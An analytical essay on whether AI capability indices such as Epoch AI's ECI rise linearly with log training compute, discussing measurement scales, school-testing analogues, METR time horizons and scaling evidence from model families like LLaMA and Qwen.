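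Accuracy is also a coarser measure, since an answer is either right or wrong. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) discusses the possibility that accuracy stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain level. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), most of the small models trained to fit a scaling law scored no better than random guessing on the benchmarks, so the researchers had to add existing open models to fit the curve from loss to accuracy. This provided enough data, but the added models were trained with different methods, so the curve no longer describes one family.

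The two-step method also accumulates errors. In the comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, its predictions of larger models' accuracy were off by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points on average, against 1.5 for their direct formula. They attribute the gap to errors in the predicted loss that grow in the second step. A 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark performance extrapolate reliably.

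Another objection, raised in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is that logistic laws assume the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance on six hard benchmarks. The models came from six families and had gone through different kinds of further training, either of which could weaken the correlation. It may be stronger within a single family, where models share data and methods.

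## Whether equal steps on the score mean equal steps in capability

People who argue for a straight line or a concave curve take the units of the capability estimate for granted. A line is straight when equal steps on one axis go with equal steps on the other. Equal steps in log compute multiply compute by equal factors. Equal steps in capability are much harder to define, because nobody can measure capability except through tests.

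On an equal-interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius temperature is close to this, since warming a litre of water from 20 to 30 degrees takes almost the same heat as warming it from 60 to 70. Finishing places in a race are not equal-interval, because the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or a minute. If a composite score only puts models in the right order, the question of whether it rises linearly with log compute has no answer.

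### Rescaling without changing a prediction

The scoring formula, σ(α(C − D)), leaves the zero and the unit of C open. Neither can bend a straight line, since a shift only moves the line up or down and a stretch only changes its steepness. Another kind of rescaling can bend it. Give every model a new capability value, G = exp(C), and every benchmark a new difficulty, H = exp(D). Since C − D = ln(G/H), the formula becomes

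score = G^α/(G^α + H^α)

Every predicted score is the same as before, including predictions for tests that no model has taken yet, so benchmark results alone cannot favour C over G. But the straight line C = k ln F + b turns into

G = e^b F^k

which is a power law. With the family average of 0.168 for k, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies G by about 1.47, so the gains grow with every step. The table applies the rescaling to four capability estimates from Ho and colleagues.

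| Model | C | Gain in C | G = exp(C) | Gain in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | – | 5.0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| o1, high reasoning setting | 2.28 | 0.31 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 2.65 | 0.37 | 14.2 | 4.4 |

The step from o1 to GPT-5 is as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured in units of C, but twice as large when measured in units of G.

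If a score rises with compute for any single model family, an analyst who is free to rescale it can make it rise linearly in log compute by replacing each value with the log compute at which the family reaches it. A straight line is therefore a finding only if something other than that family's own results determines the score's units.

### How the response curve sets the units

The analyst sets the score's units by choosing a response curve and using it for every benchmark. With the logistic curve, equal steps in the score C multiply the odds of success by equal factors. With the clipped line that Ho and colleagues tried as an alternative, equal steps in C produce equal gains in percentage points.

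A gain in raw score near the top or bottom of a benchmark counts for more in logits than an equal gain in the middle.

The benchmark data hardly distinguish between the two curves, whose R² values differ by only 0.004. AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, are both 18 points better for the logistic curve. Both versions have 253 parameters, so the gap reflects only closeness of fit, and over 1,324 scores it corresponds to a difference of about 1.4% in the average squared error. By the usual rules of thumb, 18 points is a clear difference, but those rules assume independent errors, which is doubtful when each model and each benchmark contributes many scores.

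Between the extremes, the choice between percentage points and logits matters little. If a score rises from 20% to 80% in four equal steps of 15 points, the logit rises by 0.77, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.77. The two scales diverge sharply only near 0% and 100%. They should give roughly the same results as long as most models have taken some benchmarks on which they score neither very high nor very low.

The exponential scale is a much bigger change, and there is a good reason to reject it. On the C scale, an analyst can fit every benchmark by shifting and stretching a single curve. On the G scale, this fails when benchmarks have different slopes. Take two benchmarks with H = 1. On the one with slope 1, a model needs a G of 0.25 to score 20%, 1 to score 50% and 4 to score 80%, so going from 50% to 80% takes four times as large an increase in G as going from 20% to 50%. On the one with slope 2, the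 values are 0.5, 1 and 2, and the second increase is only twice as large as the first. No shifting or stretching turns one of these curves into the other. So if the logistic formula is right and a single curve must fit some forty benchmarks of different slopes, the scale has to be C rather than G.

The units of C have some empirical content because one simple curve roughly fits many tests, which it could have failed to do. But the fit is far from exact, and there is no strong reason to expect all benchmarks to share a response curve, since the curve's shape depends on each benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions.

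Critics of composite scores also point out that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If the newest benchmarks spread the best models further apart, those models' scores will diverge faster even if real progress is steady. The scoring formula can correct for this by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes, but the correction relies on the assumption that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve. If an analyst assumes only that better models score higher, the data do little more than rank the models.

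### The same dispute in school testing

Educational researchers have argued for half a century about whether equal steps on a test scale mean equal gains in ability, because they also want to compare gains at different levels. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, analysed six sets of test data and found that the chance of a correct answer tended to rise more steeply with ability on harder questions. He showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes this correlation. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reproduces the transformation, a cubic polynomial. It makes a one-unit step at +2 on the old scale about four times as large as a one-unit step at −2. Both scales fit the answers equally well, and Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring" the original. In a 1987 passage that Ballou also quotes, Robert Mislevy concluded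 that a good fit is "not sufficient grounds to claim scale properties stronger than ordinal".

School test results show how much the choice of scale can matter. Ballou cites a 1981 test, scaled with IRT, on which American pupils' average reading score rose 91 points between grades 1 and 2 but only 5 between grades 11 and 12. Taken at face value, this steeply concave curve implies that teenagers almost stop getting better at reading. Ballou suspects that IRT scales compress the upper end. On these scales, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% counts as the same gain in ability for a hard question as for an easy one, no matter how much more a pupil has to learn for the hard one.

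Ballou asked faculty members and graduate students at a school of education to compare two imaginary pupils. One could answer two of seven simple addition and subtraction problems, and the other could answer two of seven problems involving fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. The question was which pupil had to learn more mathematics to get all seven right. Only 15 of 108 respondents said that the amounts were equal, which is the answer that follows from the IRT scale. Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder problems, 13 chose the pupil with the easier ones, and 33 said that the answer was indeterminate. Ballou notes that the survey was not scientific and that some respondents had been thinking about study time instead.

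Epoch AI makes a similar claim about the ECI. It describes the scale as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. People's impressions do not clearly agree with the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many users found the second jump less impressive. They suggest that users had already seen several good models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for older models rest on sparse data. Either explanation could be right, but it is also possible that equal gains in C are not equally impressive.

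Small changes of scale can also have large effects on comparisons. Ballou rescaled the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils with a gently curved quadratic that made the median pupil's gain the same in every grade. Before the rescaling, pupils at the 90th percentile gained 0.95 times as much between grades 2 and 3 as pupils at the 10th percentile. Afterwards they gained 7.9 times as much. A bend that looks slight on a plot of all the scores can therefore largely determine how two gains compare, and converting score gaps into compute is a comparison of this kind.

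Domingue's dissertation (2012), *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, suggests that the danger can be modest. It examined the effect of fitting the Rasch model, an IRT model that gives every question the same slope, to certain data that violate it. The estimates became compressed at the lower end of the ability scale, but the distortions were small in two simulations of how researchers use school data.

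### When equal steps are more than a convention

Ballou uses the theory of conjoint measurement to explain a gap in the critics' argument. The theory gives conditions under which a pattern of test results justifies treating score intervals as equal, without assuming the exact shape of the response curve.

Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope but one is harder. Model 1 scores 30% on the easier benchmark, and model 2, which is better, scores 30% on the harder one, so model 2's extra capability exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If model 3 scores 70% on the easier benchmark and model 4 scores 70% on the harder one, the gap between models 3 and 4 equals the gap between models 1 and 2, because both gaps offset the same increase in difficulty. If every other suitable pair of benchmarks also shows these gaps to be equal, researchers can chain such gaps into a scale with equal units, where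 only the zero and the unit size are arbitrary. Ballou notes that the theory extends to questions with different slopes if the results meet further conditions.

The exponential scale G keeps the models in order and predicts the same scores, but it makes these two gaps unequal. Ballou therefore argues that a scale can be more than a ranking even if another scale fits equally well.

However, the theory does not make C the only legitimate scale. Ballou imagines a firm that rotates its workers among its machines and records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs meet the theory's conditions and derives an equal-interval scale of worker productivity. An engineer then times the work, finds that output is the share of time the worker is busy multiplied by the share of time the machine runs, and proposes the worker's busy share as the measure of productivity.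 The theorist's measure is the logarithm of the engineer's. Both have equal intervals, but they measure different things, and the firm has to choose between them. C and G are related in the same way. Even if benchmark results met all the conditions, equal steps in C would mean equal steps against benchmark difficulty, and it could still be reasonable to prefer measuring capability in hours of work or in money.

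Checking the conditions is hard. Ballou considers it highly unlikely that real test data meet them exactly, and points out that researchers with few answers per pupil have little power to detect violations. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, tested a statistical method that allows for measurement error and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies related checks with 250 and 1,000 test-takers and notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them.

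The index data are even sparser in one respect, because only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark have a score, and the trade-off test needs several models scored on the same benchmarks. But a benchmark score based on hundreds of questions is much less noisy than a single pupil's answer. Test makers also discard questions that do not fit their scaling model, whereas Ho and colleagues took existing benchmarks largely as they found them. The partial success of their formula is therefore somewhat more informative than a good fit on a school test.

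### Time horizons as an outside yardstick

One way out is to tie the score to a quantity whose units are not in dispute. Ho and colleagues did this with METR's time horizons. Their straight-line fit, which used about 60% of the models with both measures and kept the rest for validation, corresponds to

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's C of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of 0.19 in C, or roughly 5 points on the ECI when Epoch AI launched it. The composite score fit time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

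Equal gains in C go with equal multiples of task length, so C has a meaning outside the benchmarks. Analysts still have to choose which quantity counts as capability. If they choose the time horizon, the linear relationship between C and log compute becomes a power law between the horizon and compute, with an exponent of 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the horizon by about 4.2.

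By this formula, o1 has a time horizon of 46 minutes, o3 has 108 and GPT-5 has 181. If capability is measured in minutes, the step from o3 to GPT-5, which took OpenAI four months, is larger than all the progress from the first computers to o1. Most people would find that hard to accept, which favours the logarithm. The logarithm may also be better because the time people need could grow by a fixed factor with each step in difficulty. If it does, the explosive growth in minutes comes from how human work scales and is weak evidence of how fast the models improve.

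The fit is also less independent of the ECI than it looks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures against the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. This is the same formula as the one behind C, with log horizon in place of capability and log task length in place of difficulty. Two logistic scales for the same general ability should be nearly linear in each other even if the logistic curve is wrong, because the error would bend both in a similar way. METR does add real evidence by measuring difficulty as human working time, whereas the ECI has to estimate it, but this evidence covers mostly software tasks.

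Both measures also join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones, which could distort them in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began growing faster around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They compare this with METR's finding that the doubling time of the time horizon may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a factor of 1.75. Progress may really have accelerated, but the new tests that became common around then concentrated on long reasoning and coding tasks, at which reasoning models excel. If such tests separate strong models more sharply than the formulas allow for, steady progress would look like an acceleration on both scales.

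Ho and colleagues' checks cannot separate these explanations. Their method for detecting accelerations falsely found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and the factor of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. They also looked for inflated scores on benchmarks that developers report publicly. Estimates from those benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher than from others, a difference that was not statistically significant. That check used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it cannot detect a change in the mix of tests around 2024.

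### Compute equivalents that do not depend on the units

Ballou also considers comparing gains at different levels by measuring what it takes to produce them. Two gains in test scores count as equal if they require the same teaching, whatever the scale. Ballou doubts that this can work in schools, because nobody can measure how clearly a teacher explains things. In AI, researchers can measure training compute, and within a reference family the methods and data stay the same.

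Suppose the reference family's measured scores rise with compute F along some curve C = f(F). The compute equivalent of a new model with score C* is the compute at which f(F) = C*. Now replace every score C by g(C), where g is any function that keeps the scores in the same order, such as the exponential. The compute equivalent becomes the compute at which g(f(F)) = g(C*). Since g never gives two different scores the same value, this means f(F) = C*, so the compute equivalent is unchanged.

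The invented example below has a reference family of three models. The straight-line shortcut uses the gain between the two smaller models and assumes it stays constant.

| | On the C scale | On the G = exp(C) scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Reference model, 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Reference model, 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| New model | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Compute equivalent from the measured models | between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP |
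| Compute equivalent from the straight-line shortcut | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The new model lies between the same two reference models on both scales. A more precise estimate requires interpolation, which makes the result depend slightly on the scale. A straight line between the two models gives 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the C scale and 4.0 × 10²⁵ on the G scale. More reference models would bring these estimates closer together. The shortcut's two answers differ by a factor of 2.4, and adding reference models would not make them agree, because a family whose gains are constant on one scale cannot have constant gains on the other.

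If the new model scores above the largest reference model, the measured curve gives only a lower bound on the equivalent. The choice of benchmarks can also change the result, because a model that is good at coding and poor at vision may rank above a given reference model on one set of tests and below it on another. An order-preserving rescaling cannot fix this, because the order itself depends on the benchmarks.

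The same reasoning applies to comparing two families. Rescaling the score moves points only vertically on a plot of score against log compute, so it doesn't change the horizontal distance between the two families' curves at a given level of capability. That distance gives the factor by which the better methods reduce the compute needed. Whether the factor is the same at every level of capability therefore depends on the models and not on the score's units. Whether a single family's gains are shrinking depends on both the models and the units, and this affects whether the straight-line formula exp(ΔC/k) holds.

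## What model families trained at several sizes show

Comparing models within a family is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how capability scores rise with compute, because differences between the models' scores should come from compute. Researchers have plotted capability against log compute for dozens of families, and most report a straight line. But few families have enough models, over a wide enough range of compute, to reveal a bend.

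### The four families behind the compute slope

Ho and colleagues expected the relationship to be linear and fitted a straight line to each family. Their main estimate excludes distilled models and uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose k of 0.15 lowers the average from 0.168 to 0.1625.

Their paper does not give the compute range of each family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists training compute for many open models, calculated at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The table combines the two sources. Its values in ECI points are approximate, converted at about 26 points per unit of C.

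| Family | k | Gain in C per tenfold compute | Gain in ECI points | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 11 | 4.0 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 12 | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7 | about 7 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 9 | not stated |

The range for Llama 3.1 is an inference from the rule, assuming that the models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, saw the same 15 trillion tokens that Ruan and colleagues list for the earlier Llama 3 models. The first two families span factors of 14 and 10, and Llama 3.1 spans a factor of about 50.

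Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in only three sizes each, so the fourth model in those families may be an unreleased size or a second version of a released one. If it is a second version, the family has only three distinct levels of compute.

The families also differ in what changes from one size to the next. All the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the largest used ten times the compute of the smallest only because it has ten times as many parameters. The smallest was trained on 286 tokens per parameter and the largest on 29. The k of 0.20 therefore measures the gain from training a bigger model on the same text. A developer with ten times the compute would usually use more text as well, which could change the gain.

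Distillation can also lower the estimate of k, because it raises the scores of small models at the left end of the line. This could partly explain Qwen's lower value. Ho and colleagues considered the same explanation for Llama 3.1 but knew of no evidence that Meta had distilled its smaller models. They trust that family's k less than the others but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

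### How much curvature a few models can reveal

A straight line fits the scores of any two models exactly, and a parabola fits any three, so a researcher needs at least four models to fit a parabola and have a data point left over to judge the noise.

To see what this means in practice, suppose that a family follows the curve

C = a + sx + qx²

where x is log₁₀ F and C is in ECI points. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is s + 2qx. If the family spans S powers of ten, this gain changes by 2qS between the smallest and the largest model. A straight line has q = 0, and a concave curve has a negative q.

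Suppose also that each model's score carries an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. This is close to the 0.85 points implied by Epoch AI's interval for o1. With four models evenly spaced in log compute, least squares estimates the change 2qS as

(4.5/S) × [(C₄ − C₃) − (C₂ − C₁)]

The square bracket compares the gains of the last and first steps. It contains four errors of one point each, so its standard error is 2 points, and the standard error of the estimated change is 9/S points. For a family that spans one power of ten, that is 9 points, nearly as large as the family's whole gain.

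The table gives the same calculation for three sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and for two hypothetical families for comparison. The last column shows how large the change must be for a standard test at the 5% level to detect it four times out of five.

| Family | Range of compute | Average gain per tenfold | Standard error of the change in gain | Change detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
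| LLaMA, four sizes | 14-fold | 11 | 9.2 | 26 |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 10-fold | 12 | 13 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1, three sizes | 50-fold | 7 | 5.8 | 16 |
| Imaginary, four sizes | 1,000-fold | 10 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Imaginary, eight sizes | 1,000-fold | 10 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

If a family's scores follow a parabola, the gain per tenfold increase in compute can fall at most from twice its average to zero, because with any larger fall the biggest model would score below a smaller one. For LLaMA, the largest possible fall is therefore about 22 points per tenfold, but the test can't detect a fall smaller than 26. The largest possible falls for the other two Llama families are also too small to detect. Even if a family's gains had fallen to zero at its largest model, these data would often not show it.

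The calculation understates how hard it is to detect curvature, because it treats the size of the noise as known. Estimating the noise from the same four models leaves one degree of freedom after fitting the parabola. The estimated curvature must then be more than 12.7 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96 times.

A wider range of compute helps more than extra models. Going from four evenly spaced models to eight lowers the standard error by 16%, while doubling S, the range in log compute, halves it. A wider range also contains more of the bend, which makes a given curve much easier to detect.

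The average gain is far easier to measure. Under the same assumptions, its standard error is 0.8 to 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute for the three Llama families. The difference between Llama 2 (12 points) and Llama 3.1 (7 points) is about three times its standard error, so it is probably more than noise in the scores. A single concave curve through all three families would produce a smaller gain per tenfold increase at higher compute, but so could a change in training methods or data.

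### Principal components in 21 families

Ruan and colleagues cover far more families. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. All 77 were base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further to act as chatbots.

A principal component analysis of the scores finds the weighted sum that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together account for about 97%.

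In every family with a controlled training recipe and comparable compute figures, the first component rises with log training compute, and a straight line fits with an R² above 0.9. These families include BLOOM, which is multilingual, and StarCoder, which was trained on program code. The second and third components also rise roughly linearly, but with weaker correlations.

An R² above 0.9 is weak evidence against a bend. Suppose a family's gains per unit of log compute shrink steadily from twice the average at the smallest model to zero at the largest. With four models at the LLaMA family's compute levels and no noise, a straight line fits the scores with an R² of 0.94, so the family would meet the criterion even though it had stopped improving.

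The first component also differs from the ECI because it averages raw percentages, while the ECI's scoring formula uses logits. When a family scores near the top or bottom of several benchmarks, a trend that is linear on one scale will be curved on the other.

The clearest exception that Ruan and colleagues report is Phi, Microsoft's family of small models trained largely on synthetic text. Phi-1.5 scores 43.9% on MMLU, while LLaMA 7B scores 35.7% with 34 times the compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the recorded compute omits what other models used to generate Phi's training text. Phi therefore departs from the pattern in its height, b. The data contain only two Phi models, too few to show whether the family's line is straight.

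Ruan and colleagues also use the straight line to express any model's capability as an equivalent amount of Llama 2 compute, with the same formula that converts ECI scores to compute equivalents. They fit the line to three models that span a tenfold range of compute. This doesn't affect their forecasts of benchmark scores, because the conversion is only a linear change of units, but it would matter to anyone who read the converted values as real amounts of compute.

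Those forecasts did well. In most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They also published formulas in advance and later checked them against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B. But the formulas predict one set of benchmark scores from another, and compute is used only to label the axis. Their success supports the idea that a few capability numbers explain many benchmarks, but it is little evidence of how those numbers grow with compute. When the researchers predicted four difficult tasks from training compute instead, the forecasts were much worse, which they attribute to differences in efficiency between families.

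### A bend that several benchmarks share

Ruan and colleagues published scores that allow a rough version of the shared-bend test, in which a bend in C should appear in every benchmark's logit in the same proportion. The LLaMA family suits this test because its two smaller models were each trained on 1 trillion tokens and its two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, and within each pair the larger model used about twice the compute. The table shows how much the logit rose within each pair on four multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

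| Benchmark | Logit gain, 7B to 13B | Logit gain, 30B to 65B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.49 | 0.23 | −53% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.21 | 0.09 | −58% |
| HellaSwag | 0.19 | 0.11 | −43% |
| WinoGrande | 0.25 | 0.17 | −33% |

All four gains shrank, by a third to somewhat more than a half, as expected if the family's capability is concave in log compute. This pattern also appears in one of the families from which Ho and colleagues derived their straight line.

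The evidence is still thin. The four benchmarks all test the same four models, so if one model turned out unusually well or badly, the results on all four would shift together. LLaMA gains about 3.3 ECI points per doubling on average. If that gain halved between the first pair of models and the second, it might fall from 4.4 points to 2.2. With errors of one point per model, the standard error of that 2.2-point difference is 2 points.

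The results for Qwen1.5, an earlier Alibaba family, are more mixed. Its seven sizes span a factor of 180 in compute. The models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters were each trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and those with 7 to 32 billion on 4 trillion, so the models within each group again differ only in size. The next table shows the logit gain per tenfold increase in compute within each group. The last two columns use scores corrected for random guessing, assuming a guesser would get 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the other benchmarks.

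| Benchmark | 0.5B to 4B | 7B to 32B | 0.5B to 4B, corrected | 7B to 32B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| HellaSwag | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| WinoGrande | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.26 |

Without the correction, the gains shrink on two benchmarks and grow on the other two, so whether the composite score bends depends on which benchmarks the index contains. With the correction, the gains roughly halve on two benchmarks, shrink by a sixth on MMLU and grow slightly on WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues' scoring formula lacks this correction, so an index built on it would tend to hide a bend at the low end of these benchmarks.

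Results from the two families together lean towards a concave curve, but the bend varies across benchmarks and is not large compared with the noise. A proper comparison would fit both a line and a curve to one family's capability estimates and check which better predicts the estimate for a larger model left out of the fit. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues report such a comparison.

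### Small models at fourteen sizes

Truong and colleagues found straight lines using a better design than the LLaMA comparison. Their 14 model sizes span a factor of 250 in parameters, and at least as much in compute if the larger models were trained on at least as much text as the smaller ones. With errors of the same size, 14 evenly spaced models over that range would give a standard error for the change in gain less than a third as large as LLaMA's. A strong bend should be visible in their plots, and they report none on any of the ten benchmarks, but they do not publish a measure of how well the lines fit.

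The paper's headline number of 6,612 model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) overstates the evidence that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The paper used the checkpoints to estimate the difficulty of 37,682 questions. To relate ability to compute, it used only the final checkpoint of each model size, because the compute of earlier checkpoints could not be worked out accurately. Each fitted line therefore has at most 14 points.

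Most of the results use ability estimates based on the probability that a model gives to the correct option, which changes more smoothly than right-or-wrong marks. The reported trend is similarly linear with right-or-wrong marks, so the straight line does not seem to depend on the smoother measure.

They also tested the line on held-out data. They estimated the question parameters on five of the 25 data mixtures and kept the other 20 for testing, with only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate each model's ability. For each test mixture, they fitted the line to the smaller models, extended it to 1 billion parameters and predicted the accuracy of the largest model. They then measured the share of pairs of mixtures that the predictions ranked correctly.

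The two-step method predicts the loss first and then accuracy from the loss, which implies a concave curve. When both methods used the probability of the correct option, the straight line did as well as the two-step method on three benchmarks (MMLU and the easy and hard ARC science questions) and better on four others. The line gave no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

If all 20 mixtures follow the same concave curve at different heights, a straight line overestimates every large model by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly. A straight line does not guarantee correct rankings either, since Truong and colleagues also plot straight lines for the three benchmarks whose rankings they could not predict. They attribute these failures to the questions, which are nearly all equally difficult and so distinguish poorly between models. On BoolQ, the standard deviation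 of question difficulty is 0.19, compared with 0.55 on the hard ARC questions.

Another of their tests bears on whether one number can measure ability on both easy and hard questions, as a composite score requires. They estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the curve on the harder half, without looking at the models' answers there. The predictions closely matched the real curves, as did predictions from the easy ARC set to the hard one. Within this range of small models, the same ability number worked for both levels of difficulty.

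The largest of these models has about a seventh as many parameters as the smallest LLaMA model, so the trend could bend at larger sizes.

### Whether the score mostly measures size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that when researchers extract a general ability from many language models' benchmark scores, the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. It makes the same claim about the first component that Ruan and colleagues use. This is because principal component analysis finds the direction in which models differ most, and the 77 models of Ruan and colleagues range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters.

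The thesis fits its own model, which accounts for size separately, to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. This model fits better than ordinary factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappears. Its capability estimates also predict scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method does.

If an index mostly captures model size, its close relationship with log size is partly a result of how researchers built the index. This weakens any argument based on a high correlation across many models. The way the index was built does not explain why the relationship should be linear, because an index could also follow size closely along a curve.

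When an index covers models from different developers and years, its scores also reflect much more than size. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scores 30.9% on MMLU, while Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, scores 57.9%. Llama 3 8B has about as many parameters as LLaMA 7B but was trained with 18 times the compute, and it scores 66.5% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for LLaMA 7B.

The objection is much weaker within a single family, because the models differ in little besides size and the compute that goes with it. Any score that varies systematically within the family must therefore be a function of size, and the family claim is about the shape of that function.

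The compute slope also depends on which abilities the index contains. The fit gives a low benchmark slope to a benchmark whose results do not follow the common factor, so that benchmark has little influence on C. The compute slope therefore describes the abilities that grow with size, and others may not grow at all. In the Pythia family of research models, the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, scores 47.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model with 12 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, scores 33.0%. TruthfulQA is not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used.

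## Whether the compute slope changes with scale and training method

The compute slope k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families that Ho and colleagues fitted. Some of that spread is noise, but k may also depend on how a developer trains a family or how much compute the family uses. If it does, a single rate for converting points into compute would be wrong for most families, even if each family lay on its own straight line.

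### Shifting a line and tilting it

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise the intercept b and leave the slope k unchanged, so the compute needed for a given score falls by the same factor at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵. They consider the alternative, that better methods raise k, in an appendix.

Suppose the old method follows C = k₁ ln F + b₁ and the new one follows C = k₂ ln F + b₂. To match a new model trained with compute F, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

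exp((b₂ − b₁)/k₁) × F^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the second term is 1 and the factor is constant. If the new slope is steeper, the factor grows with F. In the invented example below, both methods score 100 at 10²² FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 12 with the new one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method | Extra compute the old method needs to match |
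|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10²⁴ | 120 | 124 | 2.5 times |
| 10²⁶ | 140 | 148 | 6.3 times |

A tilt does not invalidate a compute equivalent calculated from one reference family, because the calculation uses only that family's k. With a tilt, however, an average k may not describe any real family, and an efficiency gain measured on small models does not carry over to large ones.

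Ho and colleagues could not properly test whether newer methods have steeper compute slopes, because they had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute. Their appendix includes a rough check. If newer methods have steeper slopes, the yearly gain in capability at a fixed compute budget should be larger for larger budgets. Their estimates are 0.9 to 1.6 units a year just above 10²³ FLOP, 0.3 around 10²⁴, 0.7 to 0.8 just below 10²⁵ and 1.2 at about 4 × 10²⁶. These estimates do not rise steadily with compute, but each comes from between three and ten models, so noise could easily hide a moderate steepening.

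### Transformers against LSTMs

The most direct evidence that the slope can change comes from a controlled experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models of two designs on the same web text at many sizes. One was the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models. The other was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had about 20 million.

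They measured the loss on next-word prediction, subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remainder. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the two fits are straight lines with different slopes when both axes are logarithmic. Given the ratio of the exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

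The measured gaps are consistent with this. At a fairly high loss, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, which the Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, which appears to draw on an earlier version of the paper, gives 6.3 and 26 for the same two points.

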